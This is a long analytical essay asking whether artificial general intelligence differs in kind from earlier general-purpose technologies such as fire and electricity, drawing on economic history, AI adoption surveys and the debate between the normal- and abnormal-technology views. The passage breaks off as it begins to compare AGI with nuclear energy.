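# Whether artificial general intelligence differs in kind from earlier general-purpose technologies

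## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference in kind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, at least as well as they can. Technology executives, economists and AI researchers often compare it, or the AI that leads up to it, with major technologies of the past such as fire, the steam engine, electricity, nuclear energy and the internet. Economists call several of these general-purpose technologies, and there is a fair amount of research on how such technologies spread and affect an economy. That research is a decent guide to what AGI will do if AGI is another general-purpose technology, but it may be wrong on the questions people most want it to answer if AGI produces its effects in a way that none of the others did.

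### The popular comparison

The best-known version comes from Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, who told a Google town hall in 2018 that AI was "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, noted that he repeated the comparison five years later on the television programme *60 Minutes*. In 2018 he was talking about danger. Fire kills people, but societies learned to use it, and he argued that AI would need the same care. In 2023 he said that AI "gets to the essence of what intelligence is". Many technologies are dangerous until people learn to handle them, but one that gets at intelligence itself might be a new kind. Pichai was making the comparison years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so rivalry with OpenAI does not explain where it came from. By 2023,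 though, Google had a clear interest in it, since chatbots threatened its search business and a factual mistake in a public demonstration of its own chatbot had wiped $100 billion off its market value.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, called AI the new electricity, meaning that it would reach into nearly every industry, as electric power had. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) cites him among writers on how organisations should manage that change. Ng has a commercial interest in the comparison, because he has founded companies that teach AI and help businesses adopt it. His claim is much weaker than Pichai's, because it puts AI level with electricity.

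On 2 September 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that keeping AI out of a country would be about as bad an idea as keeping out electricity a century ago. According to IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026), a wire report of the meeting, he accepted that governments could regulate AI differently and could build or rent data centres, but he called the use of AI "not negotiable". He also said the world would need far more computing infrastructure, and OpenAI stands to gain from its construction. In March, Altman had described intelligence as a utility that people would buy "from us on a meter", which Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, thought a surprisingly clear account of the future he imagines. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, told the same ministers to treat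 AI like roads, electricity and the internet, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*, reported that hundreds of people were protesting outside against AI and data centres, among other things.

People with a stake in AI can still be right about it, so none of this refutes the comparison. More importantly, the speakers are making different comparisons. Altman also predicted that in a decade people would talk about AI less because they would expect it everywhere, which is roughly what happened to electricity. His prediction puts AI in the same series as electricity, while Pichai's 2023 remark that AI goes beyond electricity puts it outside that series, though it can sound like a more enthusiastic version of the same claim.

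### General-purpose technologies

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gives the standard definition of a general-purpose technology, which has three criteria. The steam engine illustrates each one.

A general-purpose technology performs some generic function that a large part of the economy can use. For the steam engine, that function was continuous rotary motion. Few people watching someone sew, polish or cut by hand would have thought of using a turning shaft. But once engines could turn a shaft cheaply enough, inventors found ways to adapt those jobs and many others so that a turning shaft could do them.

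The technology also keeps improving. Steam engines produced motion more cheaply over time, which lowered costs for the industries already using them and drew in others that had found steam too expensive.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the remaining criterion innovational complementarity. A better engine makes it more profitable for a mill owner to invent better machines to attach to it, and better machines make it more profitable to improve the engine. But neither side can collect the whole benefit of what it invents. The engine builder cannot charge for everything the mill owner gains from a better engine, and the mill owner earns nothing from the extra demand for engines that a better loom creates. Other trades use the engine too, so each trade's purchases help pay for improvements that the rest enjoy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model this as a game in which each sector chooses its own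 technology while taking the others' choices as given. If the sectors deal only through arm's-length sales, innovation is "too little, too late". They also expect every such technology to reach diminishing returns eventually and to be replaced by a successor from new science.

So the definition implies that these technologies work through many separate parties, each of which invents its own part and waits on the others.

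The category of general-purpose technologies is loose. No threshold sets how many sectors must use a technology, or how much it must improve, before it counts. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a later definition by the economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues, which they admit is very broad. It requires much initial scope for improvement and, eventually, wide use, many uses and many spillovers. Because some of these conditions need only be met eventually, nobody can be quite sure that a technology qualifies until afterwards. The list they draw from the literature includes factories, railways and mass production alongside steam power, so it puts ways of organising work in the same category as machines. Nuclear energy, a regular entry in popular lists, mostly fails to qualify because its effects stayed within a few domains. Fire is hard to classify because the criterion of complementarity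 concerns research and development in the industries that use a technology, and early users of fire had no such industries. A category this broad can identify technologies that are useful nearly everywhere, but it is not much help in detecting novelty.

### What AGI means, and how far AI has come

AGI is harder to define than steam power. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, sort the competing definitions into three groups and find a problem with each.

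Some definitions of AGI are based on its effects on the world. The best known is OpenAI's from 2018, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No laboratory can test for that, because the result depends not only on the system but also on society. Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Which work is economically valuable also changes, because work that machines do cheaply loses much of its value and people move to other work.

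Other definitions depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it understands causes or learns new skills the way people do. Researchers have no good way to observe this, so they have tested behaviour instead, most famously with the Turing test. They then found that they could build systems that pass such tests without the humanlike internal processes they were hoping for.

Most definitions go by performance on set tasks, usually exams and other benchmarks. Developers can train towards those without making anything more useful.

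Because AGI has so many definitions, competent people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, and others saw a marginal improvement. Companies also have a financial interest in how the term is used.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects, and that a company's announcement of AGI should change nobody's plans. They may well be right about announcements. But a system that can do most cognitive work could produce its effects in a new way even if nobody knew the day it arrived. The definition used here also concerns what a system can do and leaves open how much of that society would permit.

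AI systems in late 2026 fall in the disputed zone. They write and run software, search the web, and help with contracts and treatment plans. The newest work as agents, which choose their own actions and use tools to pursue a task over many steps, and they can work on some kinds of task for very long stretches without getting stuck. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, discuss a demonstration from May 2026 in which a few dozen of Google's agents built an operating system for $917, with no human guidance or correction during the final run. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, so much had been specified before the agents started. That same month, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who held that AI could not yet do any job from 2022 from end to end because it cannot operate without supervision.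 Long runs like Google's already cast doubt on his reason, but less on his claim about whole jobs, since a job usually includes working out what such a prompt should contain.

### Why meeting the criteria settles little

Today's AI meets Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria fairly comfortably. On breadth of use, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and surveys that found wide use among lawyers and programmers. Altman told the G20 ministers about a laundromat operator who used AI for marketing, contracts and dealing with suppliers.

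In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe improvement as a ladder, where each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do something new. Machine learning replaced hand-written rules with examples, and large language models then made a translation program almost trivial to build.

Complementarity is harder to measure, but one can see it happening. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology reports that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly to farmers, to work out personalised advice on applying pesticide. Engine builders and mill owners worked together in a similar way.

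But the class already included technologies with different functions before AI joined it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example from the 1990s was the semiconductor, whose generic function is binary logic. Chips do a bank's accounts and control the fuel mixture in a car engine. A turning shaft is no use for accounts and not much use for controlling the fuel mixture. The chip met all three criteria and also did something that no earlier member of the class had done. The criteria allow this because they cover how a technology relates to the rest of the economy, not what it does there.

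AGI could pose a similar but more awkward problem for the theory. Steam engines supplied motion, while people did the inventing, both in the engine works and in the mill. An AGI could, by definition, do much of the inventing too, which goes further than helping researchers work faster. It would satisfy the criterion of complementarity, but it would also reduce the role of the separate human parties whose waiting on one another produced "too little, too late" innovation. This does not prove that AGI would be different in kind. But AI could be both a general-purpose technology and unlike anything before it, so proving the first does not refute the second.

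### Three things "qualitatively unlike" can mean

People who call AI qualitatively unlike earlier technologies often don't make clear what they are claiming. They may mean that its effects will be larger or arrive faster. Altman told the ministers that work expected of a startup over three months now takes perhaps 17 minutes with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he predicted the greatest boom in entrepreneurship the world has seen. If he is right, the change will be enormous but still one of degree, and figures on output, employment and new firms would eventually show whether it had happened.

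Another possibility is that AI works through a new mechanism. Here, a "difference in kind" means a difference in how a technology produces its effects, whatever their size or speed. A steam engine powers a loom but has no part in deciding what cloth to weave. To find out whether AI differs in this respect, we have to examine what it takes over from people and what it leaves to them, because growth figures don't measure this. A new mechanism need not be important, since a machine that chose its own tasks but did them badly would differ in kind and still have almost no value.

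The remaining possibility is a break, after which history becomes a poor basis for prediction. Thompson illustrates this with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Computers worked through a new mechanism, but their productivity gains still came late, much as electricity's had. Familiar effects could also break the historical pattern just by coming quickly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone worry about this case. After earlier waves of automation, entrepreneurs found new uses for the labour that machines had freed, but a rapid enough change might not leave them time to do so.

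Historical patterns hold as long as their causes keep operating, so a new mechanism is about the best reason to expect a break. But it takes an argument to show that a new mechanism will break a particular pattern, and a lot of writing about AI omits it.

Even careful writers have used "transformative AI" to mean two different things, AI with certain effects and AI with certain abilities. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who set out to clarify the phrase, found four definitions in circulation. Three are based on effects. Holden Karnofsky's, for example, requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The fourth, by Horowitz, is based on ability and covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

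"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" proposes three levels of transformative AI. All three require change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Narrowly transformative AI would bring such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to war. Transformative AI would bring it to most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI would also bring change extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The paper finds no clear precedent for this top level in any single technology, only in clusters of technologies.

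Altman's comparison puts AI on the middle level, and Pichai's seems to put it somewhere above. But the scale measures the breadth and severity of effects, so a technology could reach the top by ordinary means if it were useful enough. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone explain how AI might get there by describing mechanisms, namely systems that can do most jobs or automate substantial parts of science. They also call AI "arguably unique" because it is an underlying method that yields a whole cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robotics. This claim is about the nature of AI, which their scale doesn't measure. It is also not a very strong claim, since electricity yielded the light bulb, the telephone and the electric motor.

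### The two opposed views

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the normal-technology view, that people should understand and treat AI as they do other powerful general-purpose technologies. They offer it as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for policy. In their account, researchers invent a method, firms turn it into products, people adopt the products, and then organisations, habits and laws change to suit the new way of working. Each stage can only go so fast, and the later ones depend on how quickly human institutions change, so the large economic effects should take decades even if the methods improve very fast. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Some readers have misunderstood the word "normal", and Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained that they do not mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI, like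 cars and social media, to have social effects that are hard to foresee. They say "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, except that it would not have marked the contrast with the idea of AI as an approaching superintelligence. They do not claim to know what comes after the advanced AI they describe.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, holds the abnormal-technology view, that AI will not follow the patterns of earlier technologies. It holds this view mainly because it predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, producing systems that will make present reasoning about limits obsolete. It also disputes the evidence for slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor drew from hospitals and courts, which are cautious buyers. The forecasters answer that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that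 AI is so general, and so like a human assistant, that a lawyer can consult it as they would a paralegal. The users who matter most in their scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The forecasters also dispute the example of self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because each round of real-world experience had to be safe. They reply that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the limit is how much a machine learns from each hour on the road, and that can improve.

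The reply about driving is evidence against a fixed limit on learning, although the teenager brings sixteen years of prior experience to the lesson. It doesn't address the limits set by law and organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor put most weight on those limits because they lie outside the AI, so no improvement in its design can remove them. If people go on building the products and reorganising the firms, the historical pace is a sensible default. But if AI comes to do a good part of that work as well, some of the outside limits will depend on what AI can do, and they will change as it improves. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should shift anyone's opinion of their thesis, since it never depended on capabilities stalling. That is reasonable, but evidence that AI was taking over the work of building products and reorganising firms should shift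 opinions of it.

It is possible to accept part of each view, as Thompson does. He finds that jobs and growth have so far followed the normal pattern, but he thinks the risks differ because AI develops dangerous abilities that its own makers did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in May 2026, arguing for stronger defences across society rather than extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. They conceded that an attacker can do harm with AI without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. The long record of slow adoption therefore supports much of their economic argument but not their case on misuse, which depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

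## How fire and electricity changed societies, and how the spread of AI compares

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly, largely because earlier technologies did. Economists have measured the spread of electricity, one of Pichai's two examples, in some detail, and found that most of the benefit came decades after the first factory motors. The record for fire, his other example, is much patchier, but if one well-known hypothesis is right, fire changed its users more than any machine has.

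### What fire gave early humans

Fire gave early humans heat, light after dark, cooked food and some protection from predators, though probably not all at once. In *The discovery of fire by humans*, Gowlett (2016) thinks they began by foraging around natural fires for eggs, lizards and small animals that the flames had exposed. That takes little skill, and hawks do something similar. Keeping a fire going through a wet season is harder, since somebody has to find slow-burning material such as dung and guard the fire while the others look for food. Gowlett suspects that this pushed groups towards a division of labour.

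Much later, people used fire to make other things. Neanderthals in what is now Germany heated tree bark to make pitch, probably as glue for their tools, which required keeping a fire at a high temperature for several hours. Within the last 10,000 years, people began to smelt copper and other metals. Pottery and the internal combustion engine also depend on fire.

Richard Wrangham, who studies human evolution and chimpanzees at Harvard, argues that cooking was the most important use of fire because it changed human bodies. According to Wrangham and Carmody (2010), *Human Adaptation to the Control of Fire*, people absorb food mainly in the small intestine. Microbes in the large intestine take all the energy from leftover protein and about half the energy from leftover carbohydrate. Cooking lets the small intestine absorb more, which increases the calories people get by about 12 to 35% for starchy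 foods and 45 to 78% for egg protein. Researchers long missed this because hardly any raw starch or protein leaves the body undigested. They noticed it only when they studied patients whose small intestine empties through an opening in the abdomen. Soft food also takes less energy to digest. Pythons spent 12 to 13% less energy digesting cooked meat than raw.

The evidence so far shows only that cooking helps, but Wrangham and Carmody claim that humans can no longer do without it. They know of no population that has lived on raw wild food for more than a few weeks. In a survey of 513 long-term raw-food eaters in Germany, about half of the women on a completely raw diet had stopped menstruating, even though they had blenders and could buy farmed produce from around the world all year. Human intestines are only about 60% of the size expected for a primate of human weight, and human molars are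 also small. On this account, cooking took over part of the work of digestion, and natural selection shrank the gut because a large one used a lot of energy and was no longer needed. The smaller gut would have left more energy for a larger brain, which also uses a lot.

### The dispute over when cooking began

Wrangham and Carmody date the change to *Homo erectus*, a human ancestor that appeared nearly two million years ago. It had smaller cheek teeth and a smaller jaw than earlier species, and its barrel-shaped ribcage suggests a smaller gut. Its brain averaged 849 cubic centimetres, compared with 601 for *Homo habilis*. It was also a poor climber, so it presumably slept on the ground among lions and sabre-toothed cats, and Wrangham and Carmody doubt it could have done so without fire.

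Archaeologists have found very few fires that old, and traces are common only from about 400,000 years ago. That may be partly because ash and charcoal wash away. Gowlett estimates that evidence of fire is 10 to 100 times less likely to be found than stone tools. Recent finds somewhat support Wrangham. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) tested small animal bones from deep inside a South African cave, in a layer between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old. An infrared test and a new test based on how burnt bone glows under blue light both showed that all 32 of the white and grey bones were burnt. No wildfire would have reached that far in, so somebody must have carried the fire. But most of the small bones in the cave came from barn owl pellets that covered the floor, so they are evidence of fire there but don't show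 what people ate. Marin-Monfort and colleagues think that early humans took fire from the landscape and kept it only until it went out.

Evidence of making fire is far younger than evidence of using it. At Barnham in eastern England, archaeologists found soil that Neanderthals had burned repeatedly about 400,000 years ago, along with pieces of pyrite, which sparks when struck against flint. The nearest known source of pyrite is about 40 miles away. The oldest previous evidence of fire-making was 50,000 years old (The New York Times, 2025). Michael Chazan, an anthropologist who also worked on the Wonderwerk bones, suspects that the skill was local and that many other Neanderthals lacked the materials for it.

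Other critics dispute the biology. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* argues that the start of brain growth doesn't match the evidence for fire. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* adds that managing a fire takes planning, which would have been hard for an animal with a brain barely larger than an ape's for its size, so something else must have started the growth. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* proposes that early fires served to preserve and guard meat. On that view, cooking isn't needed to explain the small teeth of *Homo erectus*, which could cut up food with stone tools and ate a lot of soft fat.

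Wrangham (2017), in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic*, conceded that no proposed date for the control of fire was satisfactory. No hearths support an early date, but a late date leaves the small teeth of *Homo erectus* unexplained, and human anatomy changed too little around 400,000 years ago to reflect a change as important as the start of cooking. Gowlett's position seems about right. He thinks the cooking hypothesis is in a sense proved, since people today need cooked food, but nobody can yet tie the change to one moment. The evidence that humans came to depend on cooking is stronger than the evidence that cooking caused the brain to grow.

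### What "more profound than fire" would have to mean

Even the weaker claim is hard to meet. Humans evolved bodies that could not manage without fire, and a technology that doubled everyone's income would not be more profound than that. AI would have to change what people are, or make them at least as dependent on it as they are on cooked food. If Pichai meant this, he was making a forecast, because nothing observed by 2026 could establish it. Natural selection is too slow. The ability of some adults to digest milk evolved within the last 7,000 years, and biologists consider that fast. People's habits can change much sooner, but these changes are reversible.

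He may have meant that AI will lead to more technologies than fire did. That would be easier to check, since inventions can accumulate within a lifetime. But fire has led to far more so far, including the production of the metal in every computer.

Cooking with fire does some of the work of breaking down food that jaws and guts used to do. Technology has therefore been taking over the work of human organs since people first cooked, and AI does not differ in kind merely because it takes over some of the brain's work. Anyone who argues otherwise would have to explain what is special about the brain's work.

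Fire is close to useless as a guide to how fast AI might spread, because the evidence so far suggests that people used fire for several hundred thousand years before they could make it.

### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in most nineteenth-century American factories. The engine turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, and other belts carried it between floors through holes that also let fires spread. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working, and turning the shafts alone used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room stopped. The machines had to stand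 in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

The first factory motors, in 1883, were tiny. As larger ones became available, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with them but kept the shafts and belts in place. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. This was convenient if the mill was some distance from its source of water power, but work on the factory floor changed little.

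In the 1890s some manufacturers divided the shafting into short lengths and gave each its own motor, which engineers called group drive. General Electric was probably the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors at its own works in Schenectady, New York. One workshop could now stop its machines while the next kept going. Factories typically burned 20 to 25% less coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even the largest of these savings cut total costs by less than 1%.

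The last step was unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. Machines that share a motor rarely all need full power at once, but a separate motor has to be big enough for its machine's peak. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity.

Electric drive was worth installing because it let factories remove the overhead shafts. Managers could put machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved steadily from one to the next, and could shift a machine without stopping its neighbours. Cranes could travel where the shafts had been. By 1901 manufacturers were reporting 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports were given at engineering meetings by people who had already bought the motors, so they may overstate the gains.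 But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power, which is hard to explain if the only benefit was a lower coal bill.

### Why the gain waited until the 1920s

Engineers knew by about 1901 where the main benefit of electricity lay, but the economy as a whole didn't get it until some twenty years later. Electric motors took over slowly, supplying under 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929, according to Devine.

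Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the electrification era from 1894, when electricity reached 1% of the power used in the median manufacturing industry, to around 1930, when adoption levelled off. By then nearly 70% of American households had electricity. Growth in output per hour fell when electricity arrived and began to rise only after 1915. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that manufacturing output relative to labour and capital together grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The surge was widespread, with growth speeding up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

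The standard explanation of the delay comes from the Stanford economic historian Paul David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes its main passages. David blamed the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". The owner of a working mill built around shafts could cheaply attach a motor to them and get a small benefit. The large benefit required a new layout and often a new building, ideally on one floor, and few owners would scrap a working mill to get it. Architects and engineers also had to work out the details for each kind of factory, and for a long time few of them had the experience.

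Electricity was expensive at first. David and Wright found that its real price fell substantially only after 1914 to 1917, as large regional power stations replaced factories' own generators. Prices fell partly because utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build bigger networks. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants.

Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then passed laws that kept it from resuming. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers became more selective, and workers stayed longer in their jobs. David and Wright think electrification and these labour market changes reinforced each other, since electrified plants benefit from experienced,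 careful workers. If they are right, the delay of about forty years before the surge was partly due to the circumstances of the American labour market. The history doesn't support assuming that the same delay will apply to AI.

Computers are a better precedent for slow diffusion, because they show that a technology can improve very quickly without spreading faster than its predecessors. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the arrival of computers to 1971, when Intel introduced its first microprocessor. Relative to other prices, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 10,000, while the price of electricity had fallen by a factor of 10. Yet households bought personal computers only about as fast as they had taken up electricity, and firms took up computing more slowly. Jovanovic and Rousseau found this puzzling, and suggested that computers were hard to learn and that buyers may have held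 off because they expected prices to keep falling.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, which seemed to support the economist Paul David's argument that computers, like electric motors, would take decades to raise productivity. But this argument can't be used to treat a lack of gains from AI as evidence that large ones are coming, because a technology that will never raise productivity also shows no gains at first.

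### The speed limits on AI

Kapoor and Narayanan see a separate speed limit at each of their four stages, from invention to adaptation.

They think research habits limit the invention of new methods. Researchers crowd around popular ideas and for decades neglected neural networks, on which nearly all current AI depends. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the last decade. This is the weakest of the limits, because the pace of invention depends on who or what is doing the research. But their argument rests on the later stages, so it doesn't depend on this limit.

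AI methods are slow to become applications where a system has to learn from the real world and mistakes have serious consequences. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself in an afternoon, but nobody can test a drug or a tax policy that way. Societies probably won't allow many more experiments on people just because an AI could learn from them.

AI adoption is slow in work with serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think caution is a large part of the reason and is often justified. A tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed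 doctors with false alarms.

In the last stage, adaptation, factory owners had to move their machines. An office that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is roughly like a mill that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts. It gets some benefit, but perhaps not the main one.

### The reply that people don't wait for institutions

Scott Alexander, a writer and doctor who set out the reply for the AI Futures Project, thinks this evidence from the 2010s is out of date. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor then had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its records and train its staff, and even the most adventurous hospital was probably rather careful. Now a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether anything is missing, as Alexander and a growing number of his colleagues regularly do. In one survey, use of AI among legal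 professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and in another, 62% of programmers already used it. Many people use it against company policy.

Alexander concludes that the boldest users will set the pace. He also objects to counting hours of use, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has transformed shopping. And a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. Some journalists suspected that this had happened with the American tariffs of 2025, because popular models gave much the same formula when asked. The government denied it. Whether or not it happened, the example shows how a very short use could have very large effects.

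The reasons for the earlier delays also apply less to AI. Electricity's effects were delayed until old buildings wore out, but a law firm can reorganise its research without replacing its office. The effects of personal computers may have been delayed while people learned to use them, whereas a chatbot takes instructions in ordinary language. The remaining obstacles are mostly legal and organisational. Some are serious, but it isn't obvious that they would delay AI's effects by forty years.

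### What the surveys of AI use show

Three economists, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, have collected the best American data on the spread of AI. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that they ran the first nationally representative survey of generative AI use in August 2024 and have repeated it every quarter. In the first survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it only occasionally, and it helped with 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

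For the economy, hours matter more than users. To a first approximation:

*gain in output per hour = share of work hours that use AI × extra work done in each of those hours*

The 2024 estimate was a gain of 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that people got 25% more done per hour with AI than without it.

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The share of work hours in which they used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the same period. If the 25% still holds, the gain is about 1.6%.

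The survey now includes a question about time saved, so the 25% assumption is no longer necessary. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The reported savings add up to 2.17% of all work hours. Since 6.3% of work hours involved AI, an hour with AI did the work of about an hour and twenty minutes without it.

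| Estimate | Share of work hours using AI | Extra work per hour of use | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, low | 0.5% | 25% | 0.125% |
| August 2024, high | 3.5% | 25% | 0.875% |
| Second quarter of 2026, same 25% | 6.3% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026, workers' own reports | 6.3% | 34% | 2.2% |

The rows for 2024 and 2026 come from different methods, so the difference between them is a poor measure of growth. The quarterly series on time saved is a better one. It rose from 1.41% in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.81% two quarters later, then more slowly to 2.17% over the following year. If people had turned all the time they saved into output, AI would have added a bit under 0.4 percentage points to growth in output per hour over that last year. Growth varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons, so the effect would be hard to detect in the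 national figures. The FRED Blog says only that it could show up there in the years ahead.

David and Wright cite an estimate that American private output relative to labour and capital grew by about 22% over the decade of the 1920s surge, or roughly 2% a year. The two measures differ, but on this evidence AI's contribution is clearly well below the growth that followed the redesign of factories. The series on time saved also shows no acceleration up to mid-2026, although a few quarters of survey data are limited evidence.

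Most of the increase in hours worked with AI has come from new users. Dividing those hours by the number of users suggests that the average user used AI for about 15% of the working week in 2024 and 16% in 2026, if users work the same hours as everyone else. In a forty-hour week, that is a little over six hours, and AI saves about two hours.

St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) similarly describes adoption across jobs as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. More than 40% of job tasks have at least a fifth of workers using AI for them, and fewer than 3% have at least half. In the research behind that summary, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that some people use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work. Measures of how well AI suits a job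 explained only about half of the variation between workers. This fits Alexander's picture of individuals who go ahead on their own, though many people in the same jobs haven't followed them.

### First use and depth of use

Alexander is right about how quickly people started using generative AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 40% of American adults had taken it up within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. They object that the comparison ignores how much people use each technology, and that a computer was a major purchase. Chatbots are often free, and people use them on phones and computers they already own, over a network that took decades to build. The internet therefore explains part of the speed, and it is a reason to expect the next AI product to spread quickly too.

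The surveys fit the normal-technology view better on depth of use, though even here AI has been quick. Sixteen years after the first motor in a factory, motors supplied under 5% of the power for machinery. Generative AI reached 6.3% of work hours in less than four years. The comparison is loose because one figure is a share of power and the other a share of hours, but it doesn't support the idea that AI is spreading at electricity's pace. The average user still saves about two hours a week, which looks more like the effect of a better tool in an old job than of a redesigned job.

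The measure of time saved could be wrong in either direction. Workers may overestimate how much AI helps them, or may not spend the time they save on more work. But the highest answer they can give is "more than 4" hours, so a programmer whose agents do thirty hours of work in a week is counted the same as a colleague who saves five. The survey also covers only people's own use of AI at work, so it would miss a system that answers a company's customers without an employee's involvement. These gaps are small while most people use AI as an assistant, but they would become large if agents took over whole projects, which is the case the abnormal-technology view is about.

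Electricity had bold users too. A few manufacturers put a motor on every machine before 1900, and General Electric, which sold motors, was among the first to reorganise its own works around them. These firms showed everyone else what was possible, but the national figures did not change until ordinary factories followed, and the timing of that depended on the state of their old plants.

The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, so it doesn't require the whole economy to adopt AI quickly. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, and unlike mill owners, they have no old equipment to wear out before they switch. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. A few thousand researchers at an AI company could be using AI for most of their work without noticeably changing the national average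 of 6.3%. General Electric's motors helped it make motors, but they did not help it think of better ones. If AI helps the companies that build it think of better AI, average use across the economy will be a poor guide to how fast the technology improves.

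## Where the comparison with nuclear energy holds and where it fails

Electric motors took about forty years to change how factories worked. The first atomic explosion came less than seven years after the discovery of fission in 1938. People who expect AI to change the world abruptly therefore tend to prefer nuclear energy as a precedent. But "nuclear energy" can mean a threshold in physics, a way of generating electricity, or a weapon that governments try to keep from spreading, and AI may resemble one of these but not the others. It could need strict international control, for instance, even if it improves smoothly.

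### How a chain reaction starts

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the fragments fly apart with a great deal of energy, and usually two or three new neutrons come out. Some of these escape, and other atoms absorb some without splitting. The rest cause more fissions. Physicists use k, the multiplication factor, for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes:

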